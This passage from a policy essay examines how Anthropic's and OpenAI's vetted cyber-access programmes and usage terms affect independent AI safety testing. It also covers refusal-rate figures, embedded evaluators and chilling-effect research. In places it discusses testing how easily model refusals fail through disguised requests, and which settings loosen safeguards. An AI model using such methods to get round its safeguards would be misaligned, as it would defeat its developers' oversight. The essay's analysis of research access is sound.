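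Broad terms also let a company act early. Anthropic can suspend an account on suspicion. If it had to wait until a user had clearly crossed a precise line, that user might already have a working exploit (a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw). This supports giving companies the power to suspend accounts quickly, which the safe-harbour proposal largely preserves, but it does little to justify a general ban on good-faith testing.

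### Anthropic's programme, from application to revocation

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, each with its own conditions.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
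| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

An independent researcher can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone, because Anthropic may ask her for a live selfie. She describes her security work and how she would use Claude, then accepts the programme's terms. A university would apply as an organization, giving its registration number and confirming that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived API keys.

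Red Team Access requires more paperwork. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability or with a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without either must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Companies that test their own systems must document their security programme, for example with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. All of these organizations need background checks and devices that they control.

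Anthropic lists the evidence it expects from in-house teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. Academic groups do not fit neatly into these categories. A university laboratory that studies how well Claude writes exploits would probably have to apply as an in-house team and submit documents proving that the university has a security programme. The laboratory might never have dealt with the people who hold those documents.

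Anthropic emails a decision or a request for more information. If an organization qualifies only for a lower tier, it can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. After approval, an administrator must assign access to particular staff on most products. An organization that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

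By default, participants must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A tester would therefore leave Anthropic a record of her work on its model. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Participants need separate approval to do security work for customers, and they can be removed for doing it without that approval.

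### OpenAI's Trusted Access and its Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's programme started with three routes to access, described in the company's *Cyber Safety* guide for developers. Individual users could verify their identity on a ChatGPT page. Companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws.

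In April 2026 OpenAI added more tiers and gave the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited preview of the next version in May. In August OpenAI reorganized the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the automatic filters that screen security requests to the general-purpose model. Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do specialized security work.

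OpenAI says it considers both individuals and organizations. It checks their identity, monitors their use and requires them to attest to their purpose in writing. Individuals must also own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in, and a passkey stored on a phone does not count.

Blue approval gives users less access to more capable models. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has reduced refusals only for Red users, while Blue users get the standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to extend the reduced refusals to Blue. GPT-6.1 Terra also requires Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red.

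A person can lose Daybreak approval by removing the security key or switching off the required account protection. Restoring the setting doesn't restore the approval, so she has to verify her identity again and reapply, and she may be refused. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it. She keeps her ChatGPT account, so losing approval is a much milder penalty than a ban.

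### What the 95% figure means for an unvetted tester

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, it published an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced security requests, such as those about chaining exploits, getting past a login and gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
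| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One sample request asked for a complete Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, and the other models refused. OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty and does not state how many there were. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence of how the ordinary model handles everyday security questions, which it may answer.

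The test measures a model's willingness to respond, which can differ greatly from its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed only 2% of these requests. Yet it outperformed GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns in another OpenAI test of the same kind of work, which asked models to develop a flaw in V8 into a full exploit.

An unvetted tester who sends undisguised harmful requests to GPT-5.6 Sol will learn that it refuses nearly all of them, which is useful to know and good news for the public. But she won't find out how dangerous the model's answers would be if the refusals failed. To test how easily they fail, she would have to disguise her requests, which would break OpenAI's terms.

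Blue access would barely help her, at least with requests like these. The half-point difference suggests that most of the refusals come from the model's training, which Blue leaves in place, rather than from the filters it removes. Red access would get her answers, but from a separate model for approved security professionals, so her results might not hold for the one the public uses.

### Permission to use a model, but not to test it

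Both companies still require vetted users to obey the full usage policy, including OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing". This greatly limits what the programmes do for safety research. In these programmes, "red teaming" means using a model to attack computer systems. A company with Red Team Access may use Claude to attack its own network, but it needs further authorization before it tries to make Claude itself misbehave.

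Measuring a model's abilities fits the rules more easily. OpenAI asks Daybreak users to limit their requests to systems they own or have permission to test, so a research group could build a practice network and record how well the model breaks into it. At Anthropic, the same group would have to argue that this counts as security work on its own infrastructure, which seems a reasonable claim for a network it built.

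Even an approved researcher must check that the looser safeguards are on. If she leaves one setting out of an API request to GPT-6.1 Terra, the model answers under its standard safeguards. OpenAI warns that an ordinary-looking response doesn't confirm that Daybreak is enabled. A study could therefore report on the wrong configuration without anyone noticing.

Anthropic says its safeguards for fields other than cybersecurity, such as biology, stay in force in every tier of its programme. Biologists have the Life Sciences Verification Program and the two companies' private bounties, but the university team with its 500 prompts about self-harm fits none of these and would have to ask each company for individual permission.

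### Who gets in, and who decides

Few people got early access to OpenAI's more permissive model. Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that OpenAI would at first limit it to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI said it would widen access over time, and has since done so to some extent. It also says its goal is for "very few users" to need the programme at all. A shortage of places would matter less if the public models answered ordinary defensive questions. By August, however, many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

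A company that chooses who receives its best tools can also be accused of favouritism. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should reach defenders broadly but increase with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Published criteria make favouritism harder, and Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence for small firms is a real concession to lesser-known applicants. But large companies can supply audits, certificates and managed devices more easily. OpenAI also lets firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco build its security models into what they sell, so admission has commercial value too.

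Relying on Anthropic for access is a bigger problem for safety researchers than for ordinary defenders. A bank's security team and Anthropic both want Claude to find holes in the bank's software, but a safety researcher may be trying to show that Claude is unsafe. Anthropic ties withdrawal of access to policy violations, which offers some protection, but it decides what counts as a violation. A tester could reasonably worry about her next renewal or application even if Anthropic never retaliated against anyone. Longpre and colleagues proposed independent review of research access for this reason.

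Location can also decide an application. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are serious because a government might force a local company to hand over its account, but an honest researcher in such a country cannot remove that risk by documenting her good faith. Anthropic has since removed these criteria from the page, which gives applicants less information.

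Governments can also block access that a developer was willing to give. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States, according to the newsletter *AI News Digest*. Even thorough vetting by Anthropic could not have exempted a foreign researcher from such an order. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, and it said in October that it was working to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad.

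Anthropic at least publishes targets for how quickly it answers applications. In October it aimed to answer all of them within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though it admits that high demand has delayed Red Team answers. OpenAI's refusal to explain failed checks is harder to defend. Explanations might teach impostors how to pass, which is a fair reason to withhold some details, but not to leave applicants unable to tell whether the obstacle was their passport, country or purpose.

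### The August 2026 lockout

Around 19 August 2026, some users whom OpenAI had already approved found that they had lost access to Daybreak Blue. They reported the problem in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One had used the access for a day and another for more than a month. Several had received no notice. OpenAI replied there that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify themselves again, and that it had emailed them instructions.

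The instructions didn't work for some of them. One user reported that the site blocked further attempts after three rejections in a row. Another wrote that support had confirmed the fault and advised reapplying. The new application came back as ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

OpenAI later apologized and called the episode its own error. In its troubleshooting guide, it says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This wording suggests that the faulty process may have approved some people who did not qualify. If so, some of the later rejections may have been correct, though rejected users had no way to find out whether theirs were.

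The posts are unverified and come from people with a reason to complain, so they can't show how many users lost access for good. Before the fault, users in another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, had described approved researchers stuck in the verification process.

The episode shows a practical risk of relying on vetted access for research. A team that compares a model's behaviour over two months needs the same permissions throughout. If it loses them after five weeks, it may have to discard the comparison, even though nobody has accused it of anything. OpenAI could reduce this risk with little effort, for instance by letting a human reviewer restore an earlier approval after a confirmed fault.

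### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

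Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

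Publication was the difficult part of the negotiations. Reuters, cited by NDTV, found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic has now given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

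Accenture is a more doubtful choice. Anthropic writes that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. But it will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture would also fail the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

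OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He hoped this first phase would lead to something closer to the original promise.

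Embedded evaluators can investigate questions that prompting a model can't answer. An outsider may discover that a chatbot gives self-harm instructions in Welsh, but someone inside the company can also ask whether the safety team knew, read the internal test results and look for the cause in the training. A company's own staff may find it hard to press such questions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI disputes their account, but METR's employees don't depend on the company they are examining for their jobs.

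The developers still choose the evaluators, so this is not strictly independent evaluation. The pledges also don't cover the outsider who found the failure in Welsh. They leave the usage policies unchanged, and either company could still close her account while METR's team is working on site.

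## Why people obey terms that are seldom enforced

AI developers have hardly ever gone to court to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that some developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against a user. They doubt that courts would uphold many of the restrictions, but think the terms may still discourage good-faith research without stopping people who mean harm. People who obey a term without being sued or threatened with a lawsuit leave little evidence that it influenced them.

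Legal scholars have studied obedience to seldom-enforced rules mostly in connection with free speech, and they disagree about its cause, which affects the choice of remedy. If researchers fear a penalty, a developer can help by promising not to impose it, but if they mainly copy their colleagues, the promise may do little until respected laboratories start relying on it.

### Fear of a legal mistake

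The standard account of chilling effects comes from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) explains it in detail before rejecting much of it. On this account, a person may feel sure that her conduct is lawful and still hesitate, because a court could decide otherwise. Rules are imprecise, judges and juries make mistakes, and a defendant has to pay for a defence even if she wins. A rational person weighs these risks and sometimes keeps quiet when the law would have let her speak. Schauer distinguished this effect from the deterrence that lawmakers intend, such as when libel law discourages people from publishing damaging lies.

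The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama's libel law made critics of public officials guarantee that their factual claims were true. The Court expected critics to hold back even true statements because they might be unable to prove them or afford to try. They would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they needed to.

Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as a result of government action. AI usage policies are private terms, so a researcher can't invoke the constitutional doctrine against OpenAI or Anthropic. But private companies can also impose losses, so people may respond to their rules much as they do to laws.

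Schauer's account also fits unclear clauses better than clear ones. Anthropic's policy does not make clear whether a tester breaches it by making a plain request for self-harm methods. A researcher who avoids such requests may be more cautious than the policy requires, and clearer wording could help her. Clearer wording would not help a researcher who avoids disguised requests, because the policy prohibits them and she would need permission to make them.

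### Following colleagues

Penney thinks Schauer's calculating person is rare. He cites research suggesting that people often don't know the law, and that the threat of punishment has "modest to negligible" effects on crime. He also points to chilling effects where nobody faced a penalty. In an earlier study, he found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading them was legal.

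Penney's own theory, which he later developed in his book *Chilling Effects* (2025), starts from conformity. People who are unsure how to behave look at what others do and approve of. Penney draws on a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but an optical illusion made it seem to move. People who judged it alone gave varying answers. In groups of three, they converged on a shared answer and kept to it when they later judged the light alone.

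Penney reports that in experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, people facing an ambiguous legal rule relied primarily on social norms, and relied on them more as the ambiguity grew. Most people also accept a general norm of obeying legitimate rules, so someone who can't tell whether a rule covers her will tend to behave as if it does.

A doctoral student whose supervisor has published a dozen jailbreak papers can see that her colleagues ignore the usage policy and keep their accounts. A researcher at a small charity has no such colleagues, so she has little besides the policy itself to guide her. On Penney's theory, the same clause could stop the charity researcher and have no effect on the student.

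This would fit Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre's impression that researchers without connections to AI companies are less willing to take the risk. But fear of a penalty would explain their reluctance just as well, since a well-connected researcher may know someone at the company who can restore her account.

Penney also stresses that chilling effects change what people do, as well as what they give up. A researcher who avoids a forbidden test might run a standard benchmark instead, or apply to a developer's private bounty program. She is still working and publishing, so outsiders may not notice any loss.

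One part of Penney's theory is awkward for critics of usage policies. He expects an ordinary statute to have some of the weakest chilling effects, and expects the effects to grow as a threat becomes more personal. A policy that millions of users accept is about as impersonal as a statute, while an email warning one researcher about her account is far more personal. If he is right, the policy alone should deter relatively few people, and individual warnings should deter a much larger share of those who receive them.

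Penney's case against deterrence seems weaker for planned research than for crime, from which much of his evidence comes. A team that spends months preparing a study has time to consider the risks and often has access to a lawyer, which is close to the situation Schauer describes. Penney's theory is more convincing for individuals without legal advice, though it is unclear how far the norm of obeying the law extends to a company's terms, which many people accept without reading. The theory can also predict opposite results in different groups, since conformity would encourage a newcomer to write jailbreaks in a laboratory where everyone else does.

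### Doubts about the evidence

Kendrick (2013), in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, accepts that chilling is probably real. She agrees that people will speak less as the risk of a penalty rises, and thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the concern merely because nobody can measure it. But she objects to courts using this concern to justify precise legal rules.

Claiming that a rule chills behavior means comparing what people did with what they would have done under a different rule, and nobody can observe the latter. Anyone proposing a remedy must also predict how people would respond to it. Kendrick concludes that judges will almost inevitably invoke the chilling effect inconsistently, with no reliable way to tell when they are right.

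Her criticism applies to the debate about AI testing. One can reasonably suspect that a ban on unsolicited safety testing prevents some tests, but the theory doesn't show whether a legal safe harbour would recover more of them than a technical one, or whether either would do more than a clearer policy. A restriction may also have no noticeable effect. In an experiment by Bedi, a private platform's restriction on speech had little or no impact on the content of restaurant reviews.

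The Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat chilling as an injury that entitles someone to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the US Army's collection of information about civilians' political activities, and the Court held that a subjective chill was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court turned away a challenge to government surveillance from groups that said fear of being monitored had affected their work. Penney quotes the Court as calling the groups' losses "self-inflicted injuries".

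Both decisions were about standing, the right to bring a case, and neither found that fear never changes behaviour. The Court has been more receptive to claims of a chilling effect where the threat was concrete. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), which arose from criminal charges under a state's anti-communist law, it accepted the chilling effect as a sufficient injury.

These decisions suggest that a researcher would have difficulty getting an American federal court to decide whether a usage policy binds her. If she obeys the policy and the developer has never threatened her, the court may see her abandoned project as a loss she chose. If she disobeys, she will probably get no ruling unless the developer sues, and OpenAI's arbitration clause would keep most disputes out of court. The legal status of a clause can therefore stay uncertain for years, and both Schauer and Penney regard uncertainty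 as a reason people comply.

### What leads a researcher to comply

A researcher may obey a term because she believes it is binding. Henderson and Lemley observe that machine learning researchers tend to take such terms seriously. Some have called it "stealing" to breach the clauses against training rival models. One prominent researcher reportedly quit Google over claims, which Google denied, that it had trained a model on GPT-4's output. These examples concern training, not safety testing, but they show that some technical experts treat the terms as real obligations.

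It can be reasonable to believe that a term is enforceable. Henderson and Lemley argue that many terms would fail in court, but they accept that some might survive, especially specific ones that the user actually agreed to. Their article gives a researcher good reason to doubt a clause, but not enough to assume she can ignore it.

A researcher may fear losing her account even if she is right about the contract. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can revoke access at any time, without persuading a judge that the user broke a valid term, and the researcher could lose the account she needs to finish her study.

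The fear of losing an account matters much less with a model such as Llama, which researchers can run without one. The policy for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, forbids users to intentionally circumvent safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. A researcher who obeys that clause must have another reason, such as believing that it binds her or wanting to avoid the cost of a possible dispute.

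Henderson and Lemley point out that corporate users may comply with terms to avoid the cost of a long lawsuit, even one they would probably win. They also report having seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, though they don't say how often. A university department with a small research budget has at least as much reason as a company to avoid a lawsuit.

Some people keep to a contract because they feel they have made a promise. Henderson and Lemley cite work by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who showed that people feel obliged to abide by contracts even when the law would not enforce them. This feeling may be stronger when users must click to accept the terms than when the terms apply automatically to anyone who uses the site. It doesn't depend on the chance of getting caught, so lenient enforcement won't remove it. Fraudsters presumably feel little of this obligation.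 Researchers may also feel a duty to warn the public about a dangerous product, and some will decide that this duty matters more than keeping to the terms.

Researchers may not be the ones who decide whether to break a provider's terms. A university lawyer who approves a breach of contract could be blamed if something goes wrong, but gets little credit if the study succeeds. OpenAI's rule that organizations cover certain third-party claims gives that lawyer a specific reason to worry. An ethics board might ask whether the team has permission to use the system. A funder could require grantees to comply with other parties' terms, and a publisher could ask authors to confirm that they complied.

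It is hard to tell how often these bodies refuse a project because of a usage policy. A study that fails an internal review produces no paper, and the developer never hears of it. Klyman and colleagues' warning about such reviews is plausible, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### A simple model

A formula can express Schauer's idea of weighing risks. A person tests a model if *B* > *p* × *L*, where *B* is the benefit she expects from testing it, *p* is the chance that the developer enforces its terms against her, and *L* is what she would lose if it did.

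Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher and a misuser each expect a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units. If banned, the researcher would lose 600, because all her other projects depend on the account and the ban could also affect her colleagues. The misuser would lose 20, the trouble of opening another account.

| | Researcher, *L* = 600 | Misuser, *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at *p* = 2% | 12, so she stays away | 0.4, so he goes ahead |
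| Expected loss at *p* = 1% | 6, so she tests | 0.2, so he goes ahead |
| Chance of enforcement at which loss equals benefit | About 1.7% | 50% |

With these numbers, any chance of enforcement between about 1.7% and 50% deters the researcher but not the misuser. A developer that raised its enforcement rate from 2% to 20% might catch the misuser more often but still would not deter him. This is the strongest form of the claim that usage policies deter the wrong people, and it depends almost entirely on the misuser being able to replace his account cheaply.

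*B* includes only the person's own gain. A study showing that a chatbot gives out self-harm instructions might be worth 1,000 to the public but only 10 to the researcher, who gets one more publication. At *p* = 2% she sensibly decides not to do the study, and everyone else is worse off.

She may also change the study rather than abandon it. If plain questions alone gave her a benefit of 7 and carried a 1% chance of enforcement, her expected loss would fall to 6, so she would run them and drop the disguised ones. Her published paper would then leave out the weaknesses an attacker would look for. A survey that counted only cancelled projects would not record this gap in the research.

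### Unknown risks and flat bans

A researcher rarely knows *p*. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 3%. The average is 1.5%, which gives an expected loss of 9, so she will test if she goes by the average. If she is more cautious and plans for the worst case of 3%, the expected loss is 18 and she will not test.

Uncertainty therefore deters cautious people whose projects would otherwise be worth the risk, though it doesn't deter everyone. If the true figure were zero, the developer could reassure the cautious ones by publishing it, without changing its policy. If it were 3%, publishing it would also deter the researcher who had gone by the average. That would be a loss for testing, but both researchers would at least know the risk.

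Legal scholars usually expect people to be too cautious when a rule is uncertain. Penney also cites Dru Stevenson's argument that some people become careless instead when penalties seem unknowable. A student testing an AI system might read a vague clause and drop her project, or she might decide that nobody can know what the clause means and carry on.

A sense of duty to keep promises adds a loss that doesn't depend on *p*. At *p* = 1%, the researcher in the table faces an expected loss of 6 and decides to test. If breaking a promise would trouble her by another 5, the total is 11 and she decides not to test. If the misuser has no such scruples, his expected loss stays the same.

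An employer's flat ban on breaching contracts makes this calculation irrelevant. If a university forbids its staff to break any third party's terms, a researcher who obeys can't run the test even if *p* is zero and the benefit is 1,000. The university wouldn't need to monitor her to discover a breach, because the methods section of her paper would describe it.

A developer that merely tolerates testing lowers *p*, but the test is still a breach and the employer's ban still applies. Under the legal safe harbour's waiver, the test is no longer a breach, so the waiver could help even a researcher who never expected anyone to sue her.

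### When the argument fails

If researchers know that enforcement is lax, and their employers don't object, the terms will deter few of them. At a 0.5% chance of enforcement, the researcher in the example faces an expected loss of 3 and goes ahead. Longpre and his co-authors had the impression that researchers favoured OpenAI's models, which fits this prediction. Henderson and Lemley also describe regular breaches of AI companies' terms. The testing that takes place despite the terms is evidence against the claim that they have frozen safety research.

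A developer that tolerates violations can stop doing so without notice. A single well-publicized suspension could persuade many researchers that enforcement is more likely than they thought. People outside the main research networks may also be the last to learn that a developer is lenient.

Even strict enforcement won't deter someone with enough to gain. For a journalist with a major story, *B* might be 50, well above an expected loss of 12. A hobbyist who can easily open another account, like the misuser, has little to lose. The argument applies best to researchers with useful but unspectacular projects who depend on their accounts or need an employer's approval.

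Usage terms can't deter people who would not have tested anyway. Many projects stop for lack of money, time or interest, and a researcher asked years later why she dropped one may blame the usage policy because that sounds more respectable.

Seldom-enforced terms can also deter some misusers. Someone who wants to generate an abusive message out of boredom might value it at 1 and his only account at 100. With a 2% chance of losing the account, his expected loss is 2, which is more than the message is worth to him, so he doesn't bother. Usage policies probably prevent some casual misuse of this kind, even if they barely affect a determined attacker.

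Identity checks could extend that deterrence by stopping banned users from opening new accounts. The misuser's loss in the table might then rise from 20 to 600, and he would stay away at *p* = 2%, as the researcher does. The researcher would still need a waiver or a promise that the developer won't close her account.

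## What has been measured about unenforced terms

Most research on how people respond to rules that nobody enforces has studied employees, tenants, internet users and computer security researchers. The employment and housing studies mainly concern unenforceable terms, which a court would refuse to uphold. AI developers' restrictions are mostly unenforced, meaning that the developers rarely or never act on them, and a court might or might not uphold them.

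### Non-compete clauses without legal force

A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a competing business for some time after leaving a job. Some American states enforce these clauses, and others, including California, almost never do. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) used this difference to test whether a clause affects workers where it has no legal force, with nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the labour force. In both groups of states, workers with a non-compete changed employers less often, and those who moved were more likely to join a firm that did not compete with their old one. Workers also gave their non-compete as a reason for turning down offers.

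In *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2020), the same three researchers estimate that about 18% of people in the labour force had a noncompete clause. The clauses were common even in states where they are unenforceable, and only 10% of employees negotiated over theirs.

These figures don't prove that the clauses kept people in their jobs. Employers decide whom to ask for a non-compete, and Starr and colleagues found the clauses more often in skilled, well-paid work, which people may have less reason to leave. The reasons workers gave for declining offers are evidence that the clauses had an effect, but people don't always know why they turned down a job.

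In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) randomly assigned non-compete clauses across about 14,000 short-term contract offers that two finance firms made to freelance recruiters. They also varied the pay, how prominent the clause was and how long it lasted. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 36–52%. All the contracts included a non-disclosure agreement, and they found no evidence that workers without a non-compete leaked more secrets. In this setting, at least, the firms could drop the broader restriction without losing the protection they wanted.

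Many of the recruiters seem not to have known about the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. Cowgill and colleagues think the results fit a model in which workers pay little attention to their contracts and are unsure whether anyone will enforce them. Penney similarly expects a personal message to deter people more than a general rule does. An AI researcher could likewise work for years without reading the usage policy, then change her plans after one warning email.

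The experiment compared contracts with and without the clause, so it measures the effect of a non-compete in general, not of an unenforceable one specifically. Freelancers on short contracts also change employers more readily than most staff, so the percentages could be quite different in a profession where people stay for ten years.

### Telling workers that the clause is void

Workers may obey a void clause because they think it is valid. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees' beliefs about their non-competes were persistently inaccurate. Employees who wrongly thought their clause was enforceable also thought a lawsuit was more likely if they went to a competitor. Prescott and Starr conclude that this mistake probably leads people to pass up better jobs.

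They then told employees in an experiment whether their own non-compete was enforceable. The information changed what employees believed and what they expected to do. However, an unenforceable clause remained a factor in the decision to take a new job, though a weaker one.

The experiment measured what people expected to do, so the correction may be even less effective in practice. Someone who says she would now accept a competitor's offer may still hesitate when her old employer's lawyer writes to her. An unenforceable term can still influence workers because an employer can threaten a lawsuit it would lose, a worker may feel bound by a promise, and the new employer may prefer a candidate without a dispute.

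### Void clauses in leases

Leases often contain clauses that the law doesn't allow, such as disclaimers of duties that landlords have regardless of what the lease says. Furth-Matzkin (2017), in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, compared 70 leases from the Boston area with Massachusetts law. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, 51 of them (73%) contained at least one unenforceable clause. Most of the people who supplied the leases were students, so the percentage may not hold for other tenants.

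Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021) reports that a much larger study of 170,000 Philadelphia leases from 2005 to 2019 found them "highly likely to contain unenforceable terms". The leases had also become much more favourable to landlords, largely because landlords increasingly used shared forms sold online for a small fee. Landlords who buy these forms may give tenants void clauses without knowing they are void.

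Furth-Matzkin also drew on a survey of 279 tenants, according to a summary of an earlier draft of her work in Public Citizen's *Paper on the Use of Unenforceable Terms in Consumer Contracts*. She concluded that tenants in a dispute are likely to treat the lease as binding and give up valid claims. A survey can't establish how tenants behave in an actual dispute. *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (Furth-Matzkin 2019) followed the survey with an experiment and found that unenforceable terms harm the people who sign them. Furth-Matzkin doubts that banning one-sided terms protects consumers much if businesses keep printing them. If she is right, a law voiding bans on good-faith AI testing would have less effect if developers could leave the bans in their published terms.

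### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013 the press began to publish documents that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency's online surveillance. The revelations didn't change what people could lawfully read, so a fall in reading about sensitive subjects might show that people were reacting to being watched.

Penney tested this in his 2016 article *Chilling Effects*, using traffic data for 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). In an interrupted time series analysis, he fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after it, then compared their slopes and measured the gap between them at that date (The Signpost, *Recent research*, 2017). The gap was an immediate drop in views of more than 30%.

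In *Chilling Effects* Penney also reports a larger fall in traffic for the topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. This supports his explanation, because a general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not obviously affect those topics most. He also applied the same analysis to overall Wikipedia traffic to rule out a general decline. Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* reports that the study linked the revelations to a long-term and possibly permanent decrease in traffic.

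The study's main weakness is that it depends on a single date. A war or a terrorist attack sends readers to the same articles, so the two trend lines partly reflect which events came before June 2013 and which came after. Penney tried to account for wars, but Motherboard points out that many other things can influence what people do online. The traffic data is also limited. The Signpost notes that the Wikimedia Foundation's combined figures for mobile and desktop views go back only to 2015. A move from computers to phones could therefore explain some of the decline.

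Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They had people rate each term for different kinds of sensitivity, which let them separate searches that might cause trouble with the government from those that would only embarrass someone in front of a friend. In a contribution to Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker wrote that there were many reasons to expect no effect, including that the revelations about NSA surveillance might have interested few people.

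Marthews and Tucker found a modest effect. According to StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), US searches for terms that might interest the government fell slightly while searches overall kept growing, but other countries showed no such change. The statistics blog called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that Penney cites a 5% decline that ended after a few months. Penney preferred Wikipedia partly because it publishes much more detailed data than Google Trends, which Marthews and Tucker used.

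A lasting fall of 30% would suggest that surveillance deters people much more than a brief fall of 5% would. Both studies found that some people avoided lawful activity that nobody had forbidden, but together they don't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

### Asking companies for permission

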